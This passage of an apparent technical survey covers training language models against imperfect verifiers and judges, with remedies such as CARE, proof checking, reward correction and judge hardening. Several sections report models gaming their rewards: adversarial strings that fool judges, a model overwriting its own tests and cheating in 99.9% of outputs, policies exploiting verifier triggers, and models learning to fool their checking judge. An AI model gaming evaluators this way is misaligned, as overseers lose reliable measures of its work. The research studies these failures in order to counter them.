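The first term pushes each problem towards its own majority answer. It shrinks as N grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves all the problems in the same direction, and it doesn't shrink with N because the shared parameter learns from every problem.

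At first the two halves cancel and F̄ is zero. Suppose chance then shifts the learner's answer to every problem slightly towards +. Problems where the learner favours + now pull harder in that direction, and those where it favours − pull less hard, so the shift grows until the learner is about 79% sure of its answers. Beyond that point, extra confidence weakens a problem's pull and the shift fades. With more problems, the learner takes longer to become sure of each answer, so the shift has more time to spread a single answer to all of them.

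Ding's simulations put the threshold at about

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(0.096/F)},$$

with F calculated from the initial probability of the majority answer. If λ is 0.1, the threshold is about 370 problems when that probability is 60%, and about 1,900 when it is 70%. The value of λ here is invented, so the resemblance to He and colleagues' results is only illustrative.

Ding also tested the explanation in a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions from the untrained network matched the outcomes of individual runs no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. A bonus for using all the answers equally did not preserve accuracy, because the instability moved to another shared direction.

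### Buying a few true labels

Wang and colleagues showed that the wrong labels cause the collapse. When they removed the problems with wrong majority labels from training, performance remained stable. Removing these problems requires knowing which labels are wrong, so they also developed a method called CARE that uses true labels for only 20% of the problems.

CARE predicts which majority labels are reliable from signs such as the spread of answers and the length of replies. It keeps the labels that look most reliable, obtains true labels for the problems where a correction would change the advantages most, and leaves out the other problems. A correction changes the advantages most when several replies are right but the majority outvotes them. If no reply is right, the true label only stops training from rewarding a wrong answer.

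The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| True labels for the 20% with the largest corrections, votes for the rest | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
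| True labels for all | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Replacing majority labels with true ones on a random fifth of the problems barely improved on voting, while CARE recovered between 55% and 88% of the gap between voting and full labelling. Much of CARE's benefit seems to come from leaving out unreliable votes, in addition to good targeting. The method in the third row uses the true answers to choose which problems get true labels, so it targets them better than CARE does, but it keeps the majority labels for all the others and does worse. Training on only the random 20% with true labels also worked better than adding majority labels for the rest.

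### Checking the majority answer with a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks the majority answer with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. Other software translates the problem and the proposed answer into Lean and searches for a proof. If it finds one, the replies that gave that answer get a reward. If it doesn't, the majority answer gets a small penalty, and the other replies get more reward if their answer is popular among the minority. Only one answer per problem needs checking, however many replies the model writes.

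They trained three models on 7,500 problems and averaged the results of nine tests, which also covered programming and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Majority vote with proof check | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True labels | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

On average, training with the proof check worked about as well as training with true labels, but results varied by test. Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 with true labels and 13.8% with the proof check, but it did better with the proof check on a test of general knowledge. About 15% of the answers the check approved were wrong, mainly because of mistakes in translating problems into Lean.

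Another comparison in the paper is a reason for caution about small differences. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when the search found no proof, and the average fell to 28.26 for the smallest model and 34.16 for the largest. They conclude that rewarding unproven majorities speeds up collapse. But this version rewards the majority answer with or without a proof, so by the paper's own formula it is the same as plain majority voting. Its results still differ from those of majority voting by 4.4 and 7.3 points, which must be due to chance or to some other difference between the runs. Both gaps are larger than the proof check's advantage over voting, which is between 0.9 and 2.8 points.

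Even a weak outside check can help. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier using software tools improved on majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and test, although only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were right. Approval can still be informative at that level, because if only 10% of all answers are right, an approved answer with a 30% chance of being right deserves more weight than the others. The method gave approved answers extra votes, and results were worse when every answer the verifier rejected was discarded.

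### Where the information comes from

When a model is trained on majority votes among its own replies, the rewards depend only on those replies. If two answer keys for the same problems disagreed, training would go the same way whichever key was correct, so the model can't learn from the votes which answers are right. The votes help only if earlier training has already made right answers more common than any particular wrong one.

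That earlier knowledge can help a lot. On AIME 2024, the untrained model's majority answers were right almost three times as often as its single answers, and training can turn some of that difference into better single answers. A true label or a proof adds information that the replies don't contain, because the reward then depends on whether the answer is right. CARE also uses its true labels to learn to predict which votes to trust.

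A model can also give itself useful feedback if checking an answer is easier than finding it. He et al. tested this on the Countdown number puzzle by asking the model to check its own solutions. Unlike a vote, this check depends on whether the arithmetic works. Two Qwen3 base models reached higher accuracy with self-checking than with a confidence reward. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, then recovered while the models kept improving. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned version of the smaller model rose from above 60% to over 80%, and this version learned from either of two sets of checking instructions. The smaller base model learned from only one set, so the model has to be able to check answers reliably.

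## How can the signal be improved, and what does each remedy cost?

A true label or a checked proof can correct a mistake whatever its cause, as it did for the self-generated labels in the previous section, but obtaining one costs money. Cheaper remedies each work against a particular kind of error. Extra graders, for example, reduce random error but can't correct a mistake that every grader makes.

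### Voting graders

Suppose a grader accepts 80% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, which gives a J of 0.5. Three such graders now judge each output and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority accepts good and bad outputs with probabilities

$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896, \qquad 0.3^3 + 3(0.3^2)(0.7) = 0.216,$$

so J rises to 0.68. Five graders would raise it to 0.78 and nine to 0.88. Each new grader costs as much as the last and adds less.

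The voting rule also matters. If all three graders must agree before an output passes, they accept only 2.7% of bad outputs but just 51% of good ones, and J is 0.49. On a prompt that the policy gets right 10% of the time, GRPO would still learn slightly faster with this rule than with majority voting, because acceptances are rarer and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards strengthens them more.

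Voting helps less when graders tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the three graders give one common verdict on 40% of outputs and judge independently on the rest. Their J is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.68, or about 0.61. Nine graders would reach 0.73, and adding more could not raise J above 0.8.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap in nine language models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

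$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2,$$

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. However many judges with this correlation vote, the result can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, since the judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the overlap could come from ambiguous sentences on which people also disagree, but the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

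In Kohli's tests, standard ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, but giving all the weight to the best judge recovered nearly half of it in one case. That judge scored 84.2%, against 77.7% for the whole panel, and the best judge also beat the panel on two of the other three tests. Kohli's conclusion that no weighting can make up for the correlation is therefore too strong. Finding the best judge takes correct answers, but a few hundred of them may be a better use of money than eight more judges. These tests didn't involve training, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that had used such a panel as a reward.

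Another way to use more computing power is to sample more replies per prompt. This reduces the random variation in each update, but the average update is still multiplied by J. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this with two small Qwen models and artificial verifier errors, and the gap in accuracy persisted despite substantially more computation.

### Correcting for known error rates

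If an engineer knows how often a verifier errs, a formula can undo the errors on average. The backward correction replaces each reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}.$$

For the single grader above, an accepted output now scores 1.4 and a rejected one −0.6. Good outputs average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 and bad ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, the same averages as with a perfect verifier.

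The correction does not identify which verdicts were wrong. After training subtracts the group average, the correction only divides the result by J, which enlarges the noise as much as the signal. In Dr. GRPO, this makes the step larger and the KL penalty relatively weaker. In ordinary GRPO, it has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace that standard deviation with an estimate of its error-free value, which they obtain by subtracting the variance that the errors add.

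They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with two public reward models, whose scores they converted into pass-or-fail verdicts. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Reward model | No correction | Corrected rewards, usual GRPO division | Corrected rewards and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |

By El Mansouri and colleagues' own algebra, the first two columns describe the same training method, so the 3.65-point difference in the first row must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. That difference is larger than either gain from the full correction. The middle column therefore doesn't support their interpretation that correcting the rewards alone does harm. The results with Dr. GRPO are more convincing, because accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points in all four combinations of model and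 reward model.

The correction requires both error rates. To estimate them, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, and made half of the correct solutions wrong by changing their numbers. By their bound, this estimates J only to within about a fifth of its value, and the number of labelled solutions needed grows as 1/J². A reward model may also accept the altered solutions more or less often than it accepts the policy's real mistakes.

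*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a backward correction and a forward one that needs only the false negative rate. The forward correction reweights the updates so that their average points in the right direction. One such weighting gives accepted outputs a weight equal to the false negative rate (here +0.2) and rejected outputs that rate minus 1 (here −0.8), so good outputs average zero and bad ones average −J. A small language model estimates the rate during training by rechecking some of the answers that the rule-based verifier rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough, and that the gains with real verifiers were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

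The small model could instead overturn the rejections itself, which may be simpler. *TinyV*, another method in the survey, does this and gained 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step. However, the second verifier can add its own false positives. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the language model rechecked every rejection with those error rates, the share of right answers accepted would rise from 90% to 98%, but J would fall from 0.90 to 0.65.

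### When the labels repeat the model's own mistakes

Both corrections assume that a verifier is equally likely to misjudge any wrong answer. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a case where this is false. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer keys contained wrong answers the model itself had produced. When half of the keys were wrong, the forward correction did no better than plain GRPO, even when given the true error rates. The four other modified algorithms didn't help either, and every method scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on clean labels did.

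When a problem's answer key contains one of the model's own mistakes, J is negative on that problem even if it is positive over the whole training set, as with the wrong majority labels in the previous section. A correction based on the overall rates multiplies the update from every problem by the same positive number, so training on that problem still moves the model in the wrong direction.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label influences training only if the policy can produce a matching output. Labels copied from the model's own mistakes always meet this condition. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong labels as from clean ones. Labels that the model seldom matches can still do harm. Training on random whole numbers as labels left the model well below its starting accuracy.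 GRPO may have contributed, because it gives a single lucky match in a group of 16 an advantage of +3.9.

Correcting the labels was the remedy that worked. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of the reference queries. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected set than on the original. One researcher had to propose each correction and another had to verify it, which is practical for 600 questions but not for the tens of thousands in a large training set.

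An audit can show where to direct that effort. In the study of leaky MBPP tests, samples taken before training predicted the later false positives, and repairing the worst 18 test suites removed about half of those false positives. Gupta and Joshi also cite an automated process that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. An audit done before training covers only the mistakes the model already makes.

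### Occasional correct verdicts

When a correct verifier can be built but needs too many resources to run at every step, training can alternate between it and one that needs fewer. Egashira and colleagues tried this on their arithmetic task. When the faulty verifier alone would have caused a plateau, using the correct one every tenth step was enough to reduce this to a delay. When the faulty verifier would have caused a collapse, using the correct one every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the correct one every second step.

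The models usually kept the rewarded habit, and the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 100%. They learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then gives every reply the same score, so the policy learns only from the steps that use the correct verifier. If that is one step in ten, the other nine use computing power without training the policy.

Checks for collapse probably need to be more frequent, because a correct verifier can only reinforce right answers that the policy still produces. After the "python" collapse, the Qwen model was right 0.6% of the time. At that rate, with four replies per question, only about one question in forty would get any right answer.

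### Hardening a judge

Engineers can also train a judge to reject inputs that fool it. *AdvJudge-Zero*, another study in the survey, searched for short strings of text that make a judge approve wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs against the judge, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so much of the improvement came from preventing a few runs with very many false positives. The fine-tuned judge also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets.

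However, a fresh search found new strings that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. A string that works 31% of the time earns more reward than honest work on any question the policy gets right less than 31% of the time. Hardening therefore makes exploits harder to find and less rewarding, but it may have to continue as the policy changes. This evidence comes from one pairing of policy and judge. Zhao and colleagues, who discovered the "Thought Process:" collapse, reduced such false positives to 0.1% by training a judge on truncated replies. Gupta and Joshi note, however, that Zhao's team tested this judge only on fixed outputs.

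Another option is to penalise the exploit without changing the judge. The agreement penalty for sycophancy does this, and *From Rebound to Remedy*, also in the survey, does the same for models that can overwrite their own tests. The method detects a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies shortcuts, and reduces the advantage of outputs that show it. With the penalty, Phi-4-mini cheated in 24.9% of its outputs, down from 99.9%, and solved 12.0% of programming problems, up from 1.2%. Such a penalty needs a detector, so it only works against errors that someone has already identified.

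### Stopping early

Engineers can limit how far training goes even when nobody knows what the evaluator's mistakes are. Early stopping and the KL penalty both do this, but they hold back good changes as well as bad ones. They can still help because a large difference in reward takes full effect sooner than a small one.

Suppose correct answers score 0.4 higher than wrong ones and flattering replies score 0.1 higher than plain ones, and the two effects are independent. Half of the model's answers are correct at the start, and 10% are flattering. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β gives these endpoints:

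| β | Correct | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 50% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 23% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 94% |

Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.1 greatly improves accuracy and modestly increases flattery. Lowering it further increases flattery with almost no gain in accuracy. If flattery had the larger reward gap, it would become dominant first, and no value of β would give most of the accuracy gain without the harm from flattery.

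Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, observed this trade-off in DPO, which has a built-in KL penalty. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions written by a 2-billion-parameter one, then trained it further on comparisons. A weak penalty worked best when the comparisons were accurate. When they came from an unreliable small model, a weak penalty lowered performance, while a strong one stopped the model from correcting mistakes it had learned from its examples. Only a narrow range of penalties in between improved performance.

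Finding when to stop training also requires a trusted score. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) found that quality began to fall within a few hundred steps of training against a weak judge. The exact point varied between runs, so an engineer can't reuse the stopping point from one run in another.

### Refreshing the proxy

Ye and Benton train a policy against a proxy judge and regularly ask an expert to score about 100 new outputs. If the expert's scores have dropped, they stop training and the expert comments on outputs from the current policy. They then use these comments to revise the proxy, so that it learns to judge the kinds of output the policy now produces. They stop promptly because they found the decline hard to reverse.

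In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, served as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised quality by 39 points out of 100 but took roughly 150,000 assessments. Training on an unrevised proxy achieved only 8% of that gain.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Share of the gain | Expert assessments, roughly |
|---|---|---|
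| Revised written instructions | up to 35% | 3,000 |
| Fine-tuning | about 80% | 7,500 |
| Fine-tuning with more feedback | 100% | 50,000 |

At ten minutes per story, a human expert would need 500 hours for the assessments in the first row, about 8,300 for those in the last, and 25,000 for direct training. With revised instructions, most of the assessments were used to check for decline and to choose between versions of the proxy.

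The results only partly support stopping and refreshing. Revising the instructions helped mainly in the first round. In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments, revised instructions achieved about 35% of the possible gain, no better than the 39% from an unrevised proxy. Fine-tuning achieved the full gain with a tenth of the expert assessments. But the fine-tuned proxies were updated on a fixed schedule, so their success supports fresh feedback more than it supports stopping at the first sign of decline.

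A proxy that learned only from the expert's numerical scores, without its written reasoning, began to mislead the policy sooner. Because the expert was itself a language model, the experiments don't show how well the method would handle human biases. If an expert is biased, a proxy that copies it more faithfully will also copy the bias.

### Improving the examples instead of the policy

Ye and colleagues instead use comparisons to revise the training examples. Their method, iterative label refinement, starts with a set of example answers that contain mistakes and a model trained to imitate them. The model writes an alternative to each example, and an evaluator chooses between the two. If the alternative wins, it replaces the example. The researchers then train a new model on the revised set and repeat the process.

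This can work with a weak evaluator if the model is already better than its examples. Suppose 30% of the examples are right, and the model's alternatives are right 40% of the time, independently of the examples. An evaluator that picks the right answer 60% of the time, when only one of the two is right, raises the share of right examples to about 40% in one round. Choosing at random would still raise it to 35%, because half of the examples would be replaced with alternatives that are right more often. The share would fall only if the evaluator picked the right answer less than 39% of the time when only one was right.

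The model was better than its examples in all the settings Ye and colleagues tested, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe replies to instructions. Refinement improved on the initial model in cases where DPO helped little or not at all. It also beat DPO when people working under time limits supplied the examples and comparisons. However, the gains were only a few points, and each round of refinement requires training a new model. When the examples and comparisons were both reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

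### What to measure

The choice among these remedies depends on which errors the evaluator makes on the policy's own outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positive and false negative rates separately at the start and end of training. For graded scores, selection error can serve the same purpose.

An audit takes a moderate amount of labelling. With correct labels for 100 good and 100 bad outputs, an engineer could estimate the J of the grader in the first example to within about 0.12, and 400 of each would halve that margin. Rare triggers are harder to detect. If a trigger appears in 1% of bad outputs, a sample of 100 bad outputs has a 37% chance of missing it. By the end of training the trigger may be in every output, and a few samples would then reveal it. The audit at the start is still necessary to find false negatives, because by the end the policy may have stopped producing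 the good outputs that the verifier rejects, as it did with fractions in the first section.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend recording a trusted score alongside the training score throughout the run. If the training score rises while the trusted one stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error. The trusted score should come from a source that doesn't share the evaluator's weaknesses. In one experiment in the survey, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the stronger judge the researchers used to check them.
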